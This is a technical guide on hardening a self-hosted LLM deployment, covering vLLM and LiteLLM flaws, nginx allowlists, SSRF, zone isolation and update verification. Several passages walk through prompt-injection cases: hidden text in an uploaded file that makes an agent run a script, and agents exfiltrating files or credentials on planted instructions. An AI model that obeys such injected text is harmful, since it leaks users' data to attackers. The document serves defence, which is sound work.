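An API key can restrict access, but only if the operator sets one. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that nearly one in ten public LiteLLM gateways accept a default key or no key. With vLLM, even a strong key protects only part of the server.

The gap is in how vLLM decides which requests need the key. A web server has several routes, which are addresses for different functions, such as `/v1/chat/completions`. In *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, Chaudary (2026) tested the key check from vLLM 0.33.0 on 9 November 2026. Without the key, a request to `/v1/chat/completions` returned 401 (unauthorised), but the same request to `/invocations` returned 200 (success). Chaudary's machine had no graphics card, so the test used vLLM's real key check with a stand-in for the model.

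vLLM's own documentation confirms the result for the full server. The key guards only routes that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. The open routes include:

- **Running the model:** `/invocations` gives access to the same functions as the guarded routes. `/pooling`, `/classify`, `/score` and `/rerank` also need no key.
- **Controlling the server:** `/pause` stops all replies, `/abort_requests` cancels work in progress, and `/update_weights` can change how the model behaves.
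- **Reading information:** `/version` and `/load` tell an attacker which flaws to try and how busy the server is.

The development setting `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1` adds a route that runs arbitrary internal commands. vLLM can also open a second port for gRPC, another request format, with no authentication or encryption.

The open routes change over time. According to an older version of vLLM's documentation, the API key protected only routes under `/v1`, and anyone could run the model through `/inference/v1/generate` without it. An administrator who blocks dangerous routes one by one has to revise the list at every update. Permitting only specific routes avoids this, because new routes are blocked by default.

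The guarded routes have also had flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) describes one that let callers use these routes without the key. The security company X41 found it while auditing the source code. vLLM checked the path in a web address that a software library had rebuilt from the request's `Host` header and path. CIRCL's *GHSA-94f4-hr76-p5j6* explains that nothing filtered the header, so a slash or question mark in it could change the path that vLLM checked. vLLM then delivered the request by its real path. Chaudary gives the affected versions as 0.3.0 up to, but not including, 0.22.0, which had the fix.

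In an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-59425, vLLM took slightly longer to reject a key when more of its first characters were correct, so a patient attacker could work out a valid key one character at a time. Version 0.11.0rc2 fixed this.

A key is still worth setting, because somebody who reaches the port through a firewall mistake won't have it. The key won't stop an intruder on the harness, where it is stored.

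### Synacktiv's proxy, socket and SSH tunnel

Senges put a reverse proxy in front of llama.cpp at Synacktiv. A reverse proxy is a web server that receives requests and passes them to the program behind it. vLLM recommends the same arrangement. At Synacktiv, a request takes four steps:

1. An employee opens an SSH connection to the GPU server through the bastion. The SSH program then forwards everything sent to port 8080 on the employee's own computer to port 80 on the server.
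2. On the server, the web server nginx listens on port 80 of 127.0.0.1 only. That address always means "this machine", so no other computer can connect to it directly.
3. nginx compares the request's method and path with a list of eleven permitted pairs, such as `POST:/v1/chat/completions`. It answers anything else with 403, "forbidden".
4. nginx passes permitted requests to llama.cpp through a Unix socket, and ordinary file permissions decide which users may open it.

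The method matters as well as the path. Synacktiv permits `GET:/props`, which reads llama.cpp's settings, but not `POST:/props`, which can change some of them.

The debugging route `/slots` shows why a short list of allowed routes helps. It once gave out everyone's prompts, and although llama.cpp's developers have since hidden them, a debugging setting brings them back. When Senges turned it on, one request to `/slots` returned another conversation's system prompt and the code that the user had pasted in. Synacktiv starts llama.cpp with an option that disables the route, and nginx would refuse the request anyway, so employees can't read each other's prompts even if an administrator turns on debugging to find a fault.

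SSH forwarding encrypts the traffic and authenticates users, and Synacktiv didn't have to open a web port to the office network. It suits a small group of technical staff. But SSH allows much more than forwarding one port, so the administrator has to restrict each login. In OpenSSH, the options `restrict,port-forwarding,permitopen="127.0.0.1:80",command="/bin/false"` beside a user's key let the user open the tunnel to nginx but not run commands on the server. Every request through the tunnel reaches nginx from 127.0.0.1, so the source address doesn't identify the user.

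### The route list in the example

The example installation has only one client, the harness, so it can use ordinary encrypted web traffic instead. nginx runs on the model server and takes over port 8080, so the central firewall needs no new rule. llama.cpp listens only on a Unix socket.

```
upstream llama {
  server unix:/run/llama-cpp/llama-cpp.sock;
}

server {
  listen 10.20.10.10:8080 ssl;

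  ssl_certificate         /etc/nginx/tls/model.crt;
  ssl_certificate_key     /etc/nginx/tls/model.key;
  ssl_client_certificate  /etc/nginx/tls/inference-ca.crt;
  ssl_verify_client       on;

  allow 10.20.20.10;
  deny  all;
  client_max_body_size 4m;

  location = /v1/chat/completions {
    limit_except POST { deny all; }
    proxy_pass http://llama/v1/chat/completions;
    proxy_buffering off;
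    proxy_read_timeout 600s;
  }

  location = /health {
    limit_except GET { deny all; }
    proxy_pass http://llama/health;
  }

  location / { return 404; }
}
```

The four `ssl_` lines turn on TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, and require a certificate from both sides. The harness checks that it has reached the real model server, and nginx checks that the caller is the harness. The installation has no DNS, so the model server's certificate has to contain the address 10.20.10.10 instead of a name. The installation should have its own small certificate authority to sign both certificates. If the office's authority signed them, nginx would accept any certificate the office had issued for a laptop or printer.

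The `allow` line repeats the firewall's rule about the source. `client_max_body_size` leaves room for a 126,000-token prompt, roughly half a megabyte of text. Turning off `proxy_buffering` lets the reply appear word by word.

The example permits two routes where Synacktiv permits eleven, because a harness doesn't need llama.cpp's own web page or its older request formats. It also writes out the forwarded path in full. Synacktiv's configuration, which Senges offers as a starting point, checks a cleaned-up version of the path against the list but forwards the path as the client sent it. If nginx and llama.cpp interpreted an unusual path differently, a request might bypass the list. Nobody has reported such a case, but vLLM's `Host` flaw came from the same kind of mismatch. nginx replaces the `Host` header by default, so an attack using that flaw would not have worked through this proxy.

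Three requests from the harness are enough for a first test. A request to `/slots` should return 404, a GET request to `/v1/chat/completions` should return 403, and any request without the certificate should return 400. In Chaudary's test, `/invocations` and `/metrics` answered requests without protection until a similar nginx list made them return 404.

The main drawback is upkeep. Certificates expire, and a forgotten renewal stops the whole service. An update to the harness may need a route that isn't on the list. Somebody then has to find out what the route does before adding it, and may be tempted to permit everything under `/v1/` instead. With vLLM, that could include `/v1/load_lora_adapter`, which, if an administrator has enabled it, changes the model's behaviour.

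Filtering requests by route leaves their contents unchecked. For example, a request to vLLM's chat route can set `n`, the number of separate replies to generate. The default limit is 16,384, and a single request with `n` that high could exhaust the server's memory. The vLLM project suggests a limit of 64 or 128 for public servers, and the limit can be set to 1 if the harness never needs more than one reply per request.

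The model server also can't distinguish between employees, because all their requests arrive under the harness's certificate. This matters with vLLM, which reuses its work when two prompts begin with the same text. The second reply then starts sooner, so one user can test guesses about how another's prompt began by timing the replies. In research cited by the vLLM project, the timing difference was almost perfectly recognisable after only eight tokens. The harness can prevent this by setting `cache_salt` in every request to a secret random value that is different for each user.

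### Web addresses that the model server fetches

A permitted request can also make the model server start a connection. If the model reads images, a request may contain an image's web address instead of the image itself, and vLLM then downloads the image. The download request comes from the model server, so any machine that trusts the model server's address will accept it. Tricking a server into making such requests is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

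gpt-oss-120b reads only text. Suppose the organisation replaces it with a model that also reads images and runs it on vLLM. An employee, or an intruder using an employee's session, enters `http://10.20.60.10/` as the address of an image. If the harness passes this on, the model server tries to contact the bastion. The bastion won't return an image, but the error message and the delay may reveal whether a machine exists there and which ports are open. If the address belongs to a security camera, the model may describe what the camera sees. In a public cloud, vLLM warns about 169.254.169.254, an internal address from which rented servers can often obtain passwords for other services.

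Ollama's command for downloading a model is open to the same abuse. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoys across the internet, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on imitation Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, attackers told the servers to download models from machines that the attackers controlled. If a server connects, the attackers learn that it accepts commands from strangers and can reach the internet. Attacks like this probably account for many of the 1,817 servers where Rapid7 found models from bare IP addresses. The proxy in the example would block this command because the route isn't on its list.

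The firewall's outbound rules are the main control for images. The firewall drops and logs packets sent to the bastion or to an internet address.

But two kinds of connection bypass the firewall. The first is from the model server to itself. If vLLM listened on port 8000 of 127.0.0.1, an image address with that port would reach it without passing through nginx and its list. Image downloads use the GET method, so they couldn't trigger `/pause` or `/update_weights`, which need POST, but they could reach some of the information routes. Having vLLM listen on a Unix socket instead prevents this, because there is no port to contact. The second is over the back-end network, where model servers that share a model can reach each other's unprotected ports directly.

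vLLM's option `--allowed-media-domains` covers both. It takes a list of sites, and vLLM refuses to download images, sound or video from anywhere else. An approved site might still redirect the download to an internal address, so vLLM also advises setting `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0`. The option checks names, not the addresses behind them. Whoever controls an approved domain could point its DNS record at an internal machine, and then the outbound rules would have to stop the connection.

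The example doesn't need web addresses, because employees upload their images to the harness, which puts the image data into the request. This makes the data about a third larger, so the administrator has to raise `client_max_body_size`. The administrator can then start vLLM with `--allowed-media-domains media.invalid`. No real site can have a name ending in `.invalid`, so vLLM rejects every web address.

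Synacktiv's setup is stricter still. It runs llama.cpp in a container with no network, so llama.cpp can't connect to any address in a request. The example can get the same effect without a container by adding `PrivateNetwork=yes` to llama.cpp's settings in systemd, Linux's service manager. The Unix socket still works, and a separate program fetches model files from the mirror.

vLLM can't run this way when two servers share a model, because it needs the back-end network. Hammouchi and Lenzini used a method on their decoys that would suit this case. They had the kernel block all outbound traffic from the user account that ran the decoy software, so a bug in that software could not send anything out. On a model server, the rule would need an exception for the other server's back-end address. An intruder would have to gain root to remove it, and the central firewall would still block connections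 to the other zones.

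## Keeping the harness and its tools off the model server

The certificate and the route list on port 8080 limit what an intruder on the harness can do to the model server. They are worth setting up because an attacker is more likely to take over the harness than any other machine in the installation. The harness reads text from outside the organisation, holds the keys to other systems and runs commands. The model server reads the same text but needs no such keys and only computes replies. Putting both on one machine saves the price of a small server, but an attacker who takes over the harness then gets the model weights too.

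### Why prompt injection keeps working

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, by sending commands and data to the database separately. David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never get such a fix, because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text. Training and filters make an attack less likely to work, but they can't rule it out. David C therefore tells designers to plan for an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can call.

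Some models resist attacks well. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, and in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. An attacker who can email files to a company can make that many attempts. The model in the example, gpt-oss-120b, is older and probably resists less well.

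### Two break-ins, on one host and in separate zones

Suppose the organisation had installed llama.cpp, the harness and its tools on the GPU server, all under one user account and with ordinary internet access. An employee uploads a supplier's price list and asks for a summary. White text in the file contains an instruction to run a script. The model replies with the tool call, and the harness runs the script with all the rights of that account.

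The other attack starts at the model server. An administrator downloads a model file containing hidden code, which runs when the file loads. On a single host, the code runs under the same account as the harness, so both attacks give the attacker the same access.

In the example installation, the harness sends the script from the price list to the tool machine, where it can read little besides the price list. To get beyond that machine, the attacker needs a second flaw, for instance in the harness's code for unpacking the script's output. Some harnesses make the attack easier by running simple tools, such as a file reader, inside their own process. If the file reader accepts any path, the attacker can use the hidden text to read the harness's key file. The example's harness therefore runs no tools itself.

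| Where the attacker's code runs | Can read | Can change | Can contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single host, after either attack | All conversations and uploaded files, the harness's keys, the weights, the local logs | All of these, and the harness program | The office network and the internet |
| Separate zones: tool machine | Files for the current task | Those files, and the output that goes back to the harness | Log host, mirror |
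| Separate zones: harness | All conversations and uploaded files, the harness's certificate and SSH key | Answers, the web page, the rules for tools, files on the tool machine | Port 8080 on the model server, port 22 on the tool machine, log host, mirror |
| Separate zones: model server | Prompts as they arrive, the weights | Replies, including tool calls, and the weights | Log host, mirror |

Even with separate zones, an intruder who takes over the harness can see everything that employees send, and can run a script in their browsers, inside the office network, by adding it to the web page. But the intruder can't alter the weights, erase the records already on the log host or contact the bastion. Administrators can therefore find out what happened and rebuild the harness from clean packages.

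An intruder on the model server can't open a connection to the harness or the tool machine, but can still use the tool machine through the harness:

1. An employee asks a question, and the harness sends the prompt to the model server.
2. The intruder's code replies with a tool call of its own instead of the model's answer.
3. The harness checks the call against its rules and runs it on the tool machine.
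4. The harness puts the output into the next prompt, and the intruder reads it there.

The allowlist permits all of these packets. In the example, the intruder gains only the current task's files, some of which were in the prompt anyway. If the harness also had a tool for searching the customer database, the intruder could read the database one query at a time. The intruder could also read an old conversation when an employee continues it, because the harness resends the whole conversation each time.

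### A fresh tool machine for every task

A script from one task could leave behind a program that reads the next employee's files. The simplest remedy is to discard the virtual machine after each task. QEMU's `-snapshot` option writes all disk changes to a temporary file, which disappears when the VM stops. When a task ends, the harness shuts down the tool machine over SSH and the service manager on the host starts a clean copy, so the harness doesn't need access to the hypervisor.

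An intruder with root on the tool VM could fake its shutdown and keep it running. The host should therefore also stop the VM after a fixed time, such as 30 minutes, whatever the VM reports. This will occasionally interrupt a legitimate task that runs long.

Two employees working at once need two tool machines. The administrator can set up a small pool, such as 10.20.30.10 to 10.20.30.13, and extend the firewall's SSH rule to those addresses. Because these VMs share a VLAN, the firewall can't block traffic between them, but the administrator can block it by marking each VM's port on the Linux bridge as `isolated`. QEMU takes a few seconds to start a VM, so it helps to keep a spare running. Firecracker can start one in under 125 milliseconds, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for organisations that run its agents.

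The tool machine should hold no passwords or keys that work on other systems. It needs a key to identify itself when the harness logs in, and perhaps another for sending log records, but neither gives access to anything else. SSH agent forwarding has to stay off on the harness, because it would let an intruder on the tool machine use the harness's keys while the connection is open.

Some tools do need a password, such as one that lets employees ask about figures in the sales database. The harness could run the query itself with a read-only account and pass the result to the tool machine. Anthropic's guide recommends a proxy outside the agent's environment that adds the password to each request. An intruder on the harness could still send queries through the proxy, but couldn't copy the password and use it later. The proxy is probably not worth running for one database and one read-only account,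 but it would be for ten connected systems.

Outbound traffic needs a short list of permitted services, and each service needs its own limits. Anthropic learned this from Claude Cowork, a desktop product that runs code in a VM. The VM was allowed to contact Anthropic's API because the product can't work without it. Someone outside the company then reported that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the user's folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. It now passes only requests that carry that VM's session token.

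Anthropic concluded that letting a machine contact a service lets it use every function on that service. In the example, the tool machine can contact the mirror for approved packages, so the mirror should refuse uploads from that machine. Otherwise a script could leave one employee's data on the mirror for a later task to collect.

Anthropic's guide also describes a VM with no network card. All its traffic goes through vsock, a direct channel between a VM and its host, to a proxy on the host. On the example's second server, this would keep the tool machine's packets out of the networking code where PwnEscape was. But it adds a proxy, and the proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed, while its hypervisors and container sandboxes held. The example keeps the network card and relies on the firewall, which is standard software.

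### Inside or outside the sandbox

Where the harness should run is less settled. Every setup in Anthropic's guide runs the whole agent, including the harness, inside the isolated environment. Claude Cowork also began with its harness inside the VM. One advantage was that no program outside the VM could grant an exception, so a persuasive prompt could not obtain one. But the product was unusable whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness out and left only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the VM still restricts the files and network that the code can reach.

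The example follows the later design, with the harness in its own VM. This suits a shared service better, because the harness stores everyone's conversations and a script from one task shouldn't run in the same VM as them. For one user with one project, keeping everything in a single disposable VM is simpler and about as safe.

Official advice supports the separation in general terms. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends segmenting agents to limit the damage from a failure, placing high-risk agents in separate domains and giving agents no write access to logs. It also recommends replacing permanent passwords with ones that expire when a job is done. In one scenario, which involves an agent that handles customer support tickets, an attacker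 compromises a scheduling component and, because the network is poorly segmented, moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

The same agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the example, which exists to work on confidential documents. But their advice also covers agents that approve payments or patch computers, which are much more dangerous than a script that can access only one copy of a spreadsheet. An organisation that gives its harness more tools moves closer to those cases.

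### Wiz's study of the LiteLLM gateway

An organisation with several harnesses or models may want a gateway between them. A gateway gives every application one address for all the models, checks each application's key and counts its usage. It can also collect many secrets. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, can store the keys for every commercial model provider a company uses, and it can connect to internal tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other software. According to Shriki, LiteLLM is present in about a third of the cloud environments that Wiz has data on.

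Wiz scanned 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways in February 2026 and published the results in September. It found that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted `sk-1234`, the example administrator key in LiteLLM's setup guide. The owners of 191 of those had set no key, so any key would have worked, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). A second scan in August found more than 85,000 gateways, but Wiz thinks most were decoys or test systems, so there is no usable current figure. Like the scans of Ollama servers, both scans missed systems behind a firewall.

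Strangers who find such a gateway can run models at the owner's expense. Wiz's researchers searched LiteLLM's code for a way to do more than this, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) describes two more flaws, which the security company Check Point reported in October.

| Weakness | Who can use it | What the attacker gets | First fixed version |
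|---|---|---|---|
| No administrator's key set | Anyone | Administrator's rights | 1.82.0 |
| CVE-2026-59821 | Administrators | Root in the gateway's container | 1.82.0 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Anyone | Connected tools that the owner opened to all users | 1.84.0 |
| Forwarding to any address | Administrators | Credentials of the gateway's cloud account | None |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any account holder | Control of the gateway | 1.83.9 |
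| CVE-2026-59823 | Any account holder | Keys for commercial models | 1.83.9 |

Wiz and LiteLLM's maintainers disagree about the severity of CVE-2026-59821. The maintainers rate it 2.1 out of 10 because only an administrator can exploit it. That rating is fair for a gateway with a secret key, but anyone who can reach a gateway that accepts `sk-1234` has administrator access. On versions before 1.82.0, they could then become root in the container with a single request. Taking control of the host would require one more step, such as exploiting a kernel flaw.

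CVE-2026-59822, the flaw that needs no account, does not lead to root. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) explains that it gives an attacker access only to the connected tools, not administrator rights. Depending on the tools, the attacker could still read a database. Attackers were using the flaw against Wiz's decoys by 7 July, ten weeks after the fix came out.

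The route to the cloud account uses a LiteLLM feature that lets administrators forward requests to any address, including the internal one from which rented servers get their credentials. LiteLLM's maintainers don't consider this a flaw because they treat administrators as trusted. Wiz demonstrated the attack, but The Hacker News found no report of anyone using it against a real gateway. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* does record attackers trying something similar, with 16 chat requests that named the same internal address as the model to contact.

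### A zone and a short list of keys for the gateway

The example has one harness and one model, so it is better off without a gateway. If the organisation later adds more harnesses and a gateway, the gateway should have its own zone, such as 10.20.80.0/24 on VLAN 80. It shouldn't run on the model server, because it accepts requests from many programs and has a long record of flaws. It also shouldn't share a zone with any harness, because it handles the prompts from all the harnesses.

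As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out, a gateway ends the caller's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the model, so every prompt and reply passes through it in plain text. The caller can't tell whether the gateway has replaced a reply. An intruder on the gateway has the same power over every harness as an intruder on the model server.

| May start a connection | To | Port |
|---|---|---|
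| Each harness | Gateway | TCP 443 |
| Gateway | Model | TCP 8080 |
| Gateway | Logs | TCP 6514 |
| Gateway | Mirror | TCP 443 |
| Administration | Gateway | TCP 22 |

These rows replace the one that let the harness contact the model server directly. A web server in front of LiteLLM should let the harnesses use only the chat route, as nginx does on the model server. CVE-2026-35029 let an ordinary account change the gateway's configuration, so one compromised harness could have taken over the gateway and read every other team's prompts. Blocking the configuration routes should stop that attack, but it might not stop one hidden in a chat request. The firewall would still drop any connection from the gateway to an address outside the table.

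The gateway needs a certificate for the model server, a separate key for each harness, and a long random administrator's key that people use only from the bastion. It should not hold passwords for tools, because the harnesses connect to the tools, and it should not hold cloud credentials or keys for commercial models. If some teams also use commercial models, a second gateway can hold those keys and have internet access, while the gateway that carries confidential prompts stays cut off from the internet.

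Keeping keys off the gateway also limits the damage from a malicious update. In October 2026 an attacker published a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the machines that installed it. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times in roughly two hours, and the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins the same day, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

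### Harmful replies on a permitted connection

Network segmentation cannot stop harmful replies, because the harness has to receive the model's replies and act on them. The firewall can confirm that a packet came from the model server, but not that the employee would want the tool call in it. A reply may be harmful because of a poisoned document, an intruder on the model server or a mistake by the model.

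Coding agents, which are harnesses for programming, do little to catch such calls. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tampered with replies before they reached four of these agents. All four ran every harmful tool call, even in their more restrictive modes. Checking domains and package names against an allowlist stopped 31–44% of the calls, and review by a second model stopped 39–64%.

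Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction existed only in the prompt, so nothing enforced it when a tool call arrived. The harness in the example therefore has to enforce its rules in its own code. The agents' built-in reviews also failed because the review requests went through the same tampered connection. If the example used a second model as a reviewer, that model would have to run on a separate machine. Otherwise, an intruder on the model server could approve the calls too.

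Limits on tools are more dependable than reviews, because a harmful reply can't trigger a tool that the harness doesn't offer. A tool that looks up one customer's orders is safer than one that accepts any database query. David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the example, the harness could block access to the sales database in any conversation that contains a file from outside the company. This will annoy employees who want to compare a supplier's prices with last year's sales. They could type in the few figures they need, or have the harness extract the numbers from the file without passing its text to the model.

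Human approval works best for a few serious actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do real damage, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. They say the system's designers, not the agent, should choose these actions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users paid less attention the more approval requests they saw. Users approved about 93% of requests, though that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests were presumably harmless. When Anthropic put the agent's commands in a sandbox, the number of requests fell by 84%, which leaves users more attention for the rest.

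The harness should build the approval page from the tool call and show the action's details, such as the recipient and the attached file. The model's explanation is no use here, because an attacker who can insert a tool call can also write a convincing reason for it.

Approval fails when the attacker has already fooled the person who gives it. In a test at Anthropic in February 2026, a colleague emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it. One step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so nothing marked it as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound traffic would have helped. A second person should approve the most serious actions, preferably someone who didn't receive the same email.

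The price list script doesn't need approval, because it can't affect anything outside its own VM. The attacker can still make the summary wrong, for instance by leaving out a price increase. The harness can at least show the employee the script and its output next to the answer, so they can check the figures against the file before signing an order.

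## Updates and model files through an approved path

In the example's six zones, only the mirror can download anything from the internet, but the software on every machine needs fixes. The scans of open Ollama servers showed that owners neglect updates even when they're easy. Updating a server without an internet connection takes extra work, so known flaws may stay unpatched for years.

Letting the server fetch its own updates creates a different risk, because it installs whatever the publisher's site offers that day, including any malicious code. Prompts, keys and the usage reports that some programs send to their makers can also leave over the same connection.

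The mirror is a compromise between the two, but it only helps if somebody checks the files before the other machines install them.

### From PyPI to the gateway

Suppose the organisation has added a LiteLLM gateway and wants a newer version. LiteLLM comes from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. The update takes five steps:

1. The mirror picks the newest release that is at least seven days old and records a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing a single byte changes it.
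2. The mirror downloads the files, compares them with the hashes and checks the publisher's signature if there is one. It never installs them, so none of their code runs there.
3. A test server installs the release, starts the gateway and sends it some ordinary requests.
4. An administrator looks at the results, adds the files' hashes to a list of approved files and signs the list.
5. The gateway downloads the files from the mirror, checks them against the signed list and installs them. It keeps the old version in case the new one fails.

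The model server follows the same steps for llama.cpp and for new weights. Two commands cover the choice and the download:

```
uv pip compile gateway.in --only-binary :all: --generate-hashes \
  --exclude-newer P7D -o gateway.txt

pip download --require-hashes --only-binary :all: \
  -d /srv/quarantine -r gateway.txt
```

The first command writes a lock file, which lists an exact version and hashes for LiteLLM and every package it depends on. `P7D` means seven days. The second command rejects any file whose hash isn't in the lock file. Both ignore packages that are available only as source code, because preparing those can run the publisher's code on the mirror.

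The test server can be a VM on the second server, but it needs its own zone, such as 10.20.90.0/24 on VLAN 90. It may contact the mirror on port 443 and the log host on port 6514, and accept logins from the bastion. It has no graphics card, so it runs a small model with llama.cpp on the processor. New weights for gpt-oss-120b can wait for an evening when nobody needs the model server. The administrator copies the model server's disk first and restores the copy if anything looks wrong.

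The most useful result of the test is a list of connections that the new release tried to make. Nothing in the zones looks up domain names, so malware trying to reach a website by name would fail before it sent a packet, and the firewall would have nothing to log. To avoid this, the test server runs dnsmasq, a small program that records every name requested and returns 192.0.2.1, an address reserved for documentation. The malware then tries to connect to that address, and the firewall logs the attempt as "refused".

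### Signed lists and The Update Framework

Checking a hash is useful only if the hash comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Linux distributions solve this with signed metadata. Debian, for example, publishes a signed file that contains the hashes of its package lists, and each list contains the hashes of its packages. A machine checks the signature, then the list, then the package. One signature therefore covers tens of thousands of packages, and an intruder on a mirror can't alter any of them unnoticed.

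The intruder can still offer old files with genuine signatures. In a rollback attack, a machine receives an earlier version with a known flaw. In a freeze attack, it receives the same list every day, so new fixes never appear on it. Debian puts expiry dates on some of its lists to limit this.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for update systems that assumes an attacker will eventually steal some of the keys. It divides the signing among four roles:

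| Role | What it signs | Where its key belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline, divided among several people |
| Targets | The name, length and hash of every file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current targets lists | On the update server |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, with an expiry date a few days or hours away | On the update server |

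A machine starts with a trusted copy of the root file. It fetches the timestamp and rejects it if it has expired, which exposes a freeze attack. The timestamp identifies the current snapshot, which identifies the right version of the targets list. The machine refuses any version number lower than one it has already seen, so a rollback fails. It then downloads the file and checks its length and hash against those in the targets list. An intruder who takes over the update server gets the snapshot and timestamp keys, but can't add a malicious file without the targets key.

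Full TUF is probably too much for six zones. A single signed list gives most of the protection if it has a number, an expiry date and a key that never touches the mirror. OpenSSH can make the signature:

```
ssh-keygen -Y sign -f approval_key -n updates approved.txt
```

The administrator runs this on an office computer, ideally with the key on a hardware token. Each machine verifies the signature with `ssh-keygen -Y verify`, rejects expired or lower-numbered lists, and then checks its downloads with `sha256sum`.

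Since November 2024, publishers on PyPI have been able to attach signed attestations, which link a file to the source code and build system that produced it. Before that, nobody could be sure that a published file matched the public source, as the programmer Simon Willison explained when attestations appeared. A popular publishing tool began creating them by default in October 2024, which covered roughly 20,000 packages, according to Willison (2026).

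### Weights in safetensors, pickle and GGUF

Older model files often use pickle, the Python format behind the flaws in vLLM and SGLang, so loading one can run code. Safetensors files can't contain code of this kind. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of numbers. The rest of the file holds the numbers. A loader reads the header, checks that the positions are valid and copies the numbers into memory.

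Safetensors protects only the weights file. Models usually come with other files, such as a chat template, and sometimes with Python code that vLLM runs if the administrator starts it with `--trust-remote-code`. The mirror can accept only `.safetensors`, `.gguf` and a few plain text formats, and it should reject `.py`, `.pkl`, `.pt` and `.bin` files in particular.

llama.cpp needs GGUF, a format that puts the weights, settings and chat template in one file. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-120b as safetensors, so somebody has to convert it. Downloading a stranger's conversion means trusting the stranger as well as OpenAI. llama.cpp includes a conversion script, and an administrator can run it on the test server and sign the result. GGUF contains no pickles, but llama.cpp still has to parse the file, and its parser may have flaws.

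Model signing extends signed metadata to a model's whole folder. The Open Source Security Foundation's format includes a signed list of every file's hash, so verification fails even if an attacker replaces only the chat template and leaves the weights unchanged. If a publisher provides no signature, the administrator can at least record the hashes on the first download and investigate if they later change. Neither method detects a model that its own publisher trained to misbehave.

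### Two malicious releases of LiteLLM

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026, by different routes.

In March, attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its build system, and uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code collected passwords and keys and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain the project did not own. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with over 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations simply took the latest version.

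The October attack began in May, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running agents. The company removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to steal a GitHub token with full control of LiteLLM's code, and then stole more tokens. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describes how the attacker pointed the release system at a malicious repository, started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally required a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish bug fixes faster, though Wang notes that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway.

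LiteLLM 1.107.0, which contained credential-stealing malware, was an official release that the project's own pipeline built and signed (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). It stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. Container images with the malware, including the one tagged `latest`, remained available for about an hour longer.

Suppose the example's gateway had been due for an update on each of those days:

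| Step | March, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | October, version 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved sources | No help: the files were on PyPI | No help: the same |
| Lock file from an earlier week | Keeps the old version | Keeps the old version |
| Publisher's signature | No help: LiteLLM adopted signed publishing afterwards | No help: the signature was valid |
| Comparison with the public source code | Would show the added code | Would show the added code |
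| Seven-day hold | Stops both versions | Stops it |
| Test server | Probably finds both | Probably finds it |
| No outbound connection from the gateway | Stolen keys stay inside | Stolen keys stay inside |

The lock file protects an organisation only until it next updates its dependencies. A lock file generated during the attack would have recorded the malware's hash as the correct one.

Comparing a release with its source works well, but few organisations would do it for every package. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the October package with the public code file by file and found that one added line in the build settings copied in a folder that existed in no public version. Singh's employer, SafeDep, sells tools for this kind of check. In March, an easier warning sign to spot was that GitHub had no matching release.

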